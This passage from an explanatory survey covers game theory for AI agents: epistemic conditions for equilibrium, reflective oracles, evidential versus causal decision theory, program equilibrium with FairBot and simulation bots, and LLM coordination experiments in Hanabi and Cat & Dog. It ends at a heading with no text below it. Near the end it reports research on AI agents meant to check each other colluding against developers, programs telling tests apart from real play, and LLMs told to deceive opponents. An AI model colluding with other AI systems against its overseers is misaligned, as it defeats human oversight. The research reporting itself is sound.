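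In Matching Pennies, the same reasoning does not rule out any choice. Showing heads is rational for the matcher if it expects the opponent to show heads. The opponent would show heads if it expected tails from the matcher. The matcher would show tails if it expected tails from the opponent, and the opponent would show tails if it expected heads from the matcher. This loop can repeat forever, and every belief in it is about a rational player. Starting at other points in the loop justifies the other choices, so all four combinations of coins are consistent with common belief in rationality. If each player is certain of what the other will do, the loser's prediction must have been wrong.

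With three or more players, the result also depends on whether a player thinks the others' choices are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which Charles can either try to guess Ann's move, for a payoff of 3 if he is right, or bet that Ann's and Bob's moves will match, for a payoff of 2. If he thinks Ann and Bob choose independently, the chance of a match is no higher than the chance of Ann's likelier move, so guessing that move always has the higher expected payoff. But if he thinks they will both follow the same coin toss, the bet has an expected payoff of 2 and a guess only 1.5. He can believe this even though neither of them affects the other.

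When players take turns, a player may see a move that no rational opponent was supposed to make. Suppose Ann can stop a game immediately, which gives her 2 and Bob 1, or pass. If she passes, Bob can stop, which gives her 1 and him 4, or pass. If he passes too, Ann can stop, which gives her 4 and him 3, or pass, which gives her 3 and him 6. By backward induction, Ann would stop at her last move, so Bob would stop at his, and Ann therefore stops immediately.

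If she passes instead, Bob learns that something he assumed is false. If he now thinks there is more than a one-third chance that Ann will pass again, he does better by passing. If Ann predicted this, passing was a good move, because she can now stop and get 4 instead of 2.

Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the result of backward induction in such games, while Stalnaker argued that it need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how players revise their beliefs after a surprise. Backward induction follows if Bob keeps assuming that everyone will be rational from now on, whatever has already happened. That assumption may be reasonable after one unexpected move, but it becomes less reasonable if they continue.

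### When do beliefs form an equilibrium?

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, asked what players must know for their beliefs to be in equilibrium. They call a player's probabilities for the others' moves a *conjecture*. In a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational.

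To see why, suppose that each of us knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational. Then you expect me to play only best responses to my conjecture about you, and I expect you to play only best responses to your conjecture about me. Our two conjectures are therefore a pair of randomised strategies that form a Nash equilibrium, because each uses only best responses to the other.

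In Matching Pennies, for example, suppose the matcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the opponent will show heads. The opponent knows this, and knows that the matcher is rational, so the opponent is certain that the matcher will show heads. The matcher knows this too, and so must be certain that the opponent will show tails, which contradicts the 60%. The only way to avoid a contradiction is for each player to think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails.

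Aumann and Brandenburger interpret a randomised strategy as the other players' uncertainty about a definite choice. Under their theorem, the beliefs are therefore in equilibrium, but the players can show any of the four combinations of heads and tails.

With three or more players, the conditions are stronger because two players might have different conjectures about the third. The players must have started from the same prior probabilities, and their conjectures must be *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that these conditions can't be weakened.

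The theorem requires players who choose at the same time to know what the others expect. It does not require common knowledge of rationality, which would not be enough for equilibrium on its own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, theorists have doubted since the 1980s that players could learn each other's expectations from the game itself. Players might learn them from a shared history or culture, or by playing the game many times.

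### Learning from repeated play

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that learning can lead to equilibrium. Their players play the same game repeatedly, and later rounds count for less than earlier ones. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees every move, and starts with probabilistic beliefs about the others' strategies. The players are *Bayesian*, meaning they update these beliefs correctly as evidence arrives and always maximise their expected payoff.

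The main condition is that each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*. In its simplest form, this means that each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. More exactly, let μ(h) be the true probability of a sequence of moves h, and let ξ(h) be the probability that the player gives it. Then for some fixed number c above zero,

ξ(h) ≥ c μ(h) for every h.

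The number c can be tiny. Suppose your opponent is using one of 1,000 deterministic strategies, and you consider them all equally likely. Each time you give a wrong move a probability of at least one half, you then rule out the strategies that predicted it, which held at least half of the remaining probability. You never rule out the true strategy, which started with a probability of 1/1,000. Ten halvings would leave less than that, so you can make this kind of mistake at most nine times.

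Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar result for strategies that randomise, in which the player's total prediction error is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the probability that the player initially gave to the opponent's true strategy. The result allows the opponent to keep changing its behaviour, as long as one of the strategies the player considers describes the changes.

Once the players predict each other almost correctly, each responds almost optimally to what the others really do. Kalai and Lehrer prove that play eventually looks almost the same as in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players can still be wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes, so the theorem covers what happens in the game but not the players' whole strategies.

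Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round and then defect forever, or that never defect first. Each of these strategies also defects forever once the other player defects. Suppose Row is certain that Column plans to defect from round ten. With the payoffs used earlier, Row does best by defecting from round nine, which is one of the strategies that Column considers. More generally, whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best response is also one of them. Once either player has defected, for example, both expect defection forever, so both should defect. The players' beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth.

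The example works because the players consider so few strategies their opponent might use. For instance, they don't consider that the opponent might forgive a defection, or cooperate only on even-numbered rounds.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

In an infinitely repeated game, a player can't give every possible strategy a positive probability, because there are uncountably many. Limiting players to strategies that an ordinary computer program could follow doesn't solve the problem, because such a program generally can't compute the best response to such broad beliefs.

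The modeller also can't fix the problem by adding whichever strategies are missing, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Suppose the second player doesn't consider the strategy that is the first player's best response. If we add it, the second player's beliefs change, and so may the second player's best response. That new best response may be missing from the strategies the first player considers, and adding it changes the first player's beliefs, so the process starts again. The modeller needs a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

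John Nachbar's impossibility theorems, published in 1997 and 2005, show how difficult this is. They apply to games like Matching Pennies, in which no option is always at least as good as the rest, and a player who must choose a definite option does worse by moving first than by moving second. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise the result, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
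- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the randomised one gives at least some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Suppose a class meets them all. The matcher's nearly best response has a corresponding deterministic strategy. Let the opponent always show the opposite side from that strategy. The opponent's strategy is in the class because we made it by swapping heads and tails, so the matcher learns to predict it and should nearly always show the winning side. But the matcher's response gives the losing side at least the minimum probability in every round, so it can't be nearly best after all.

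Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. They changed the payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. Suppose a match on heads now pays the matcher 1.01, while a match on tails still pays 1. If the matcher cares only about the current round, it is willing to randomise only if it believes the other player will choose heads with probability exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. With random payoffs, the chance that a player's beliefs ever equal the required number is zero, so rational players never randomise. But players who don't randomise can't both predict correctly and both play to win, as with the two deterministic programs. With probability one, then, the players don't learn to predict each other and don't reach equilibrium.

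### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues get around these obstacles with reflective oracles, the idealised devices that answer questions about programs that use them. They build the class in four steps:

1. List every program that can toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities for programs that may run forever, so each program on the list gives a complete strategy.
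2. Give every program a positive weight and average their strategies. A program can use the oracle to work out this average, so the average is itself a strategy on the list.
3. Have each player believe that every other player follows the average strategy. A program with the oracle can then estimate what each move is worth to the player, and the oracle settles any ties.
4. The player's best response is therefore also on the list, so the other players gave it some weight from the beginning.

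The class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, along with the best responses to beliefs about the class, so there is no need to keep adding strategies to it.

The players in this construction meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition in any repeated game with computable payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that for every margin ε, with probability one, play from some point on closely resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or know that the others are Bayesian. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. Leike and colleagues had suggested in an earlier paper that reflective oracles could meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, but they did not prove it.

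This does not contradict Nachbar's theorems, because the class does not satisfy his condition about deterministic strategies. One strategy on the list queries the oracle in each round n about what the nth program would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so each one makes a move in some round to which this strategy assigns zero probability.

Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because it depends on payoffs that can be any real number. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a payoff chosen at random from a continuous range is computable with probability zero, and the two results are about different games. The oracle can also fill in missing probabilities in a way that makes the expected payoffs of two options exactly equal, while Foster and Young's players almost never have such ties.

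The theorem therefore depends heavily on everyone having the same oracle, the assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. In partial defence, they argue that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. They also think the model is "at least distantly plausible" because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. They leave open whether other constructions could also provide a grain of truth.

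### When the agents don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs and can see every move. Wyeth and colleagues also study agents who don't know what game they are in, or even that there are other players. Each agent considers every environment that a program with the oracle could produce, including environments that contain other agents. The game can be one long series of different situations instead of repeated rounds.

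Bayesian agents can get stuck with false beliefs when their best response to those beliefs keeps them from seeing evidence that would correct them. For example, an agent that believes opening a certain door is probably fatal never opens it, and so never finds out that there is money behind it.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore use agents that follow *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs. It acts for a while as if this environment were the real one, then updates its beliefs and picks again. It may eventually pick an environment in which the door is safe, and open the door.

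An agent has to keep to each choice long enough to get the benefit of its plan. If each round counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, the rounds after the first 44 together make up less than 1% of the total value, so an agent might keep to its choice for 44 rounds. The theory requires this share to shrink towards zero, so the agent has to keep to each choice for longer and longer.

In any computable game, the probability that a given agent's strategy is within ε of a best response then approaches one. Some strategies of this kind are also limit-computable.

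The result for Thompson sampling covers far more games than the theorem for Bayesian players, but its agents don't always choose the best response to their own beliefs, as Kalai and Lehrer's maximisers do. An agent using Thompson sampling sometimes opens a door that it thinks is probably fatal. The convergence is also weaker. At any late enough time, each agent is probably responding well, but this result doesn't guarantee a time after which the agents always do.

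### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might also be unsure about its own strategy. Wyeth and colleagues discuss Self-AIXI, a 2023 design for an agent that predicts its own future moves instead of planning them. The agent works out how well each current move would turn out if its later moves were the ones it predicts, and picks the best. A chess player does something similar when she judges a position by how well she usually does from there.

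Self-AIXI's predictions can become accurate only if its beliefs about itself contain a grain of truth, meaning that the strategy it actually follows is one of those it considers. The original Self-AIXI paper assumes this is possible but does not find a class of strategies that meets the condition. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies available with a reflective oracle form such a class, and Meulemans and colleagues reach a similar result.

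Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues replace both with a single set of beliefs about whole "universes", each of which contains the agent and everything around it. Such an agent updates its beliefs after its own moves as well as after what it observes. It must give each of its possible moves a positive probability, because it has no definite beliefs about what would follow a move it is certain not to make. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

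Under these beliefs, an agent's own move can be evidence about what others will do. For example, if two agents might be running the same program, each can learn about the other by observing its own moves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that gives more weight to simpler universes always starts with some expectation that its moves are evidence about others' moves. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so the agent considers it more likely.

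When their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents also converge. They approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, which is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Two such agents can cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma if each believes the other is an exact copy of itself.

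## Does the result depend on the decision theory each agent uses?

The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues can cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents that share a reflective oracle always defect. Both kinds maximise their expected payoff, but they calculate the expected payoff of each option differently, so they apply argmax to different contexts.

To find an agent's context, the Nash product varies that agent's choice and holds everyone else's fixed. In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, Nardo calls this step the agent's *deviation map*. For the first of two agents, the map takes a profile (x, y) and an option x′ that the agent might try, and returns

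(x, y), x′ ↦ (x′, y).

This map follows causal decision theory (CDT), because it changes only what the agent's choice could cause to change. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an option by what choosing it is evidence for. If the other agent is a copy of the first, then choosing x′ is evidence that the copy will choose x′ too, and the map becomes

(x, y), x′ ↦ (x′, x′).

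Nardo suggests letting each agent have its own deviation map, and warns that the idea is speculative.

### Two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma run the same program. The table shows Row's context under each theory, with the payoffs used earlier.

| | Value of C | Value of D | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT, if Column cooperates** | 2 | 3 | D |
| **CDT, if Column defects** | 0 | 1 | D |
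| **EDT, if Column is a copy** | 2 | 1 | C |

The same holds for Column, so two CDT maximisers accept only (D, D) and two EDT maximisers accept only (C, C).

The argument for cooperating predates this notation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 1988 version by J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students doing the same sum. He argues that the players, like the students, must reach the same answer, so each should pick the one that is better for both. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

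A defender of CDT replies that Row's choice has no effect on Column's, so defecting is better for Row whatever Column does. Row's cooperating is evidence that Column will too, but it doesn't make Column cooperate. The defender can admit that pairs of cooperating copies do better than pairs of defecting ones, and still deny that either copy can choose for both. A defender of EDT will answer that the EDT copies get 2 each, while the CDT copies get 1 each.

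Even under EDT, Row needs strong evidence that Column will make the same choice before cooperating is worthwhile. If Column matches Row's choice with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p to Row and defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better only if p is above three quarters. Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on this subject, says in Filan's interview *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that people can rarely tell whether someone else, even a brother, is similar enough to them. Exact copies are common among computer programs.

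### When an EDT agent meets a CDT agent

Binmore objected to arguments like Howard's on the grounds that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently. Suppose Row is an EDT maximiser whose map treats Column as a copy, and Column is a CDT maximiser. Row accepts only C and Column accepts only D, so the joined rules return (C, D), and Row gets 0 instead of the 2 it expected.

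This result contradicts the assumption it was derived from, because Row's context was correct only if both players chose the same option. Nardo's example has the same problem. In it, an EDT satisficer and a CDT maximiser can't affect each other but are almost certain to choose the same option. The satisficer's anchor is C, which is worth 2 if the other player matches it. D is worth only 1 if matched, so the satisficer accepts only C. The maximiser accepts only D. Nardo says to discard any profile in which the two choices differ, but gives the answer as (C, D). A reader noticed that this step should discard (C, D) too, leaving no equilibrium.

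How closely two agents' choices match is a fact about the pair, so the modeller can't write one answer into Row's map and a different one into Column's. It would be safer to write down one joint probability distribution over both choices and derive each agent's context from it using that agent's decision theory. An EDT agent uses the probability of the other's choice given its own, while a CDT agent uses the overall probability of the other's choice.

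Suppose the distribution gives (C, C) and (D, D) a probability of one half each. For Row, who uses EDT, C is worth 2 and D is worth 1. For Column, who uses CDT, C is worth 1 and D is worth 2. So Row cooperates and Column defects, an outcome with probability zero under the distribution. They make the same choices for any other split between (C, C) and (D, D), as long as both probabilities are above zero.

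These two agents can reliably choose the same action only if both defect. If Row knows that Column is a CDT maximiser, Row's choice is no evidence about Column's. C is then worth 0 to Row and D is worth 1, so Row defects while still following EDT. An agent can therefore keep its decision theory when the modeller replaces its opponent, but the modeller has to work out the agent's deviation map again.

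### Agents that read each other's programs

Players can also create a connection between their choices rather than assume one. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's source code. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) bases the idea on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

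If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. CDT agents can reason this way because a player's choice of program causes the other program to cooperate or defect. The Nash product of two ordinary maximisers therefore includes this pair of programs.

Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could get by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this minimum is 1. If Row always cooperates and Column cooperates with probability 0.6, Row gets 1.2 on average and Column gets 2.4. Both players can enforce this arrangement with programs that defect against any unfamiliar program. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the players still need some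 way to settle on an equilibrium.

The copy-checking program is also fragile. Oesterheld points out to Filan that if one of the two programs has an extra space, or is written as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", both defect. Unlike a selection function, which responds only to its context, this program responds to the exact text of its opponent's code, including parts that don't affect what the opponent does.

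### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could recognise a cooperative opponent from its behaviour. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

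Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The result isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and mutual defection looks as consistent with that rule as mutual cooperation. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true.
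2. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. The proof system can establish all of this itself from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". (Logicians know how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.) If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove S. By assumption, S is then true. This shows that if L is provable, then S is true, which is what L states.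 The system can reproduce this argument, so it can prove L, and therefore S.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so it has to stop at some maximum proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs with such limits. Two bounded FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough.

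The six steps don't require the two FairBots to have the same code. The programs can contain different comments, be written in different programming languages, or even use different proof systems, as long as the proof systems share a suitable common core. But FairBot can't achieve cooperation with a copy-checker, which defects because the two programs differ. FairBot then finds no proof that the copy-checker cooperates, so it defects too, although each program would cooperate with a copy of itself.

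CupodBot, a program with the opposite default, fares worse. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when CupodBot meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, which had been an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. In the paper's proof system, it also turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

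FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. No program is best against every opponent, because for any program there could be an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

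### Cooperation by simulation

Running an arbitrary program is often easier than proving how it will behave, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by adding a small chance of stopping. With probability ε, the paper's program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

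If two of these programs meet and ε is 0.01, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each call has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after about 100 calls on average. It always ends with one program cooperating, and every earlier call copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

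A player who submits a defector instead receives cooperation 1% of the time and gets 1.02 on average, well below 2. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability p has an expected payoff of 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε). When ε is below one half, this is highest at p = 1, so full cooperation is the best response.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate. If FairBot can prove that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the simulator copies it. Provable cooperation therefore implies actual cooperation, and by Löb's theorem it follows that both programs cooperate. The simulator also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot that allows for randomness, unless PrudentBot's standard is too strict. If PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against defectors at least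 99.5% of the time, a simulator with ε = 0.01 fails because it defects against them only 99% of the time. PrudentBot then defects, and the simulator nearly always defects too.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that small values of ε can make the program slow. A more basic limit is that programs that only simulate each other can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of randomness, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Researchers describe these newer programs as more robust than copy-checkers, but Oesterheld told Filan that nobody has turned robustness into a formal solution concept.

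### Choosing how to respond

A player who submits a program chooses how to respond to others, not just what to do. In *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, the forum writer Diffractor arranges such choices in levels.

| Level | What the agent takes into account | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the other agent | An action |
| 1 | The other agent's action | An action |
| 2 | How the other agent responds to actions | An action |
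| 3 | How the other agent plans around responses | A way of responding |

Nash equilibrium belongs to level 1, and there are higher levels. Diffractor finds Nash equilibrium a questionable model of agents who can read each other's minds, because it assumes that an agent can change its plan without the other noticing.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that both get 2 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash, and that otherwise the driver who goes straight gets 3 and the other gets 1. A level 2 driver facing a level 1 driver reasons that going straight will make the other swerve, which is worth 3, while swerving will make the other go straight, which is worth 1. So the level 2 driver goes straight and wins. If r(x′) is the other driver's response to x′, the deviation map is

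(x, y), x′ ↦ (x′, r(x′)).

This gives the same context as moving first in a sequential game, although neither driver actually moves first.

In *My take on higher-order game theory*, Nisan gives a level 3 example for the Prisoner's Dilemma. One agent commits to cooperating with probability 0.51p, where p is the probability that the other cooperates. The other agent's expected payoff is then 1 + 0.02p, so it does best by always cooperating. It gets 1.02, barely more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the agent that made the commitment gets 2.49. Neither can do better without making the other worse off, but nearly all the benefit of cooperation goes to the agent that made the commitment.

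The scheme works when one agent is a level above the other. Two level 2 drivers crash because each goes straight, assuming that the other will swerve. As with the EDT and CDT agents, the modeller has given the two players deviation maps that can't both be right. Diffractor adds that an agent can't avoid this problem by always working one level above its opponent, because two such agents would raise their levels forever. If commitments take effect when agents make them, each agent also has a reason to commit before the other, which researchers call a *commitment race*.

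Nisan proposes that agents at the same level should hold consistent beliefs about each other. At level 1, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibria. At higher levels, the agents find a consistent pair of beliefs, use it to choose agents one level down, and repeat until they reach actions. Nisan expects some level 2 agents to reach outcomes where no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off, but leaves the construction of these agents and much of the mathematics for later. Diffractor describes a related scheme by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agents also step down one level at a time, but their choices can be correlated because they see the same random numbers. Diffractor says little is known about this scheme.

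### How much must agents see?

Real agents rarely see each other's complete code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Suppose each player can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure-strategy equilibria then have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection, because a cooperating player gains by secretly switching to a program that defects, and the opponent can't react to the swap. Testing a program on sample inputs doesn't prevent this if the program can distinguish a test from the real game.

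In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and let more of it survive in simulated populations where successful programs spread. They regard this partly as a danger, since AI agents meant to check each other could cooperate against the developers who use them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read strategic programs. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against a constant cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

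The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and after each match the models could read the opponent's program and rewrite their own. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the type told only to maximise its payoff took over.

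The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In later matches, the models mostly adapted their programs to what the opponent had done before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which were probably in their training data. Such strategies can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code, so the experiment is only weak evidence that language models would reach program equilibria in a single-round game.

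## What happens when separately built AI agents must coordinate or compete?

The two strangers trying to meet in New York can both follow sound decision rules and still miss each other, because meeting at either place is an equilibrium. Game theorists call the choice among several equilibria *equilibrium selection*. Two old friends might solve this problem by going where they met last time. AI agents from different developers have no such history to rely on. Yet they increasingly have to work together, for example when coding software runs models from several companies on one project.

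### A game with two conventions

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, can guess which. Together they gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns them 0.5 points.

Before Bob decides, Alice can turn on a light on his side of the wall or leave it off, without losing points either way. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game at once for 1 point.

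The players earn 10 every time if they both take "light on" to mean a cat, or if they both take it to mean a dog. Each convention is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, Alice removes the wall and Bob never guesses from the light alone, so they earn 10 − 5 = 5. Alice can't gain by using the light instead, because Bob would decline to guess and they would get 0.5.

Suppose Alice uses the light and thinks that Bob will read it her way with probability p. Her expected score is

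10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is above 5 only if p is above three quarters. If she has never met Bob and has no reason to expect one convention rather than the other, p is one half and the light is worth 0 to her. She should remove the wall. The Nash product can't tell her this, because it accepts all three equilibria. What matters is her belief about how Bob's developer built him.

### Testing agents with strangers

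Developers often train game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. A *cross-play* test instead pairs agents from separate training runs. Each trained agent has a strategy for both seats in a two-player game. If J(A₁, B₂) is the average score when agent A takes the first seat and agent B the second, their cross-play score is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

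*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between average self-play and cross-play scores to tell whether agents rely on arbitrary conventions. In Cat & Dog, two agents with opposite conventions each score 10 in self-play and −10 in cross-play, so the gap is 20.

Researchers first studied this gap closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for up to 25 points, and can help each other only with a limited number of hints about a card's colour or number. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, recount that early agents scored about 24 in two-player self-play but did much worse with partners they hadn't trained with. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) illustrates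 why. Two agents that train together can learn that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card", while a new partner would take it as a hint about blue cards.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) changed the training to discourage such habits. With their method, Other-Play, an agent practises with a partner for whom interchangeable labels, such as the colours in Hanabi, may have been swapped at random. In Cat & Dog, a convention would then score 10 half the time and −10 the other half, averaging 0, while removing the wall would always score 5, so an agent trained this way removes the wall. In tests on groups of twelve Hanabi agents with four different network designs, Other-Play significantly raised cross-play scores. According to Hayler and colleagues, the best methods designed for playing with strangers now score above 24.

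But those agents usually come from one team's code and differ only in the random numbers used in training. Real developers would each write their own version. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by training 176 agents to play Yokai, a cooperative game, using 22 versions of Other-Play that varied in details such as the network type and the learning rate schedule. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly even with themselves. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

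This result suggests that when developers agree on a training method, small differences in how they implement it may not matter. But it covers only one game and one method, and a single team built all the versions. It also doesn't cover developers who haven't agreed on a method, which is the usual situation for companies that sell language models.

### Language models as partners

Language models have read much the same text and may have picked up the same conventions, which could make them better at playing with strangers. Ramesh and colleagues had 17 of them play Hanabi. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, while most experienced human players score about 18 to 23. To test cross-play, they put one copy of Grok 3 Mini in teams of o4-mini. Playing only with copies of themselves, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between the two. In five-player games, adding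 Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, even though it took only one turn in five.

So these two models avoided the collapse seen in earlier agents. But this is only one pairing, and both models were weak enough that they may have had few private conventions that could conflict. Ramesh and colleagues also let a team that ran out of lives keep its points, whereas earlier researchers usually scored such games as zero.

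Hayler and colleagues report less encouraging results. Their prompts told the agents that they would play with strangers and should aim for high scores in that setting. In one game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted in its written reasoning that neither convention was better, then settled on "light on" for the cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "light on" naturally meant a dog and did not consider declining to guess.

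Some models couldn't coordinate even with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points in self-play and failed in 53% of games. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, several turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob couldn't infer the animal from the light.

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. The small model Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three quarters of the time, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6% to 11% of the time. More reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting and did so 74% of the time at its highest. For two smaller models, more reasoning tended to lower the score because it more often led them to assume that a shared convention existed.

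Hayler and colleagues also told some models that their partner was an identical copy. Knowing this solves the problem for copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Alice and Bob have different jobs here, so it helps only if their shared model always finds the same convention natural. GPT-5.2 did not always favor the same one. It went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light for either animal.

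### Words as a way to coordinate

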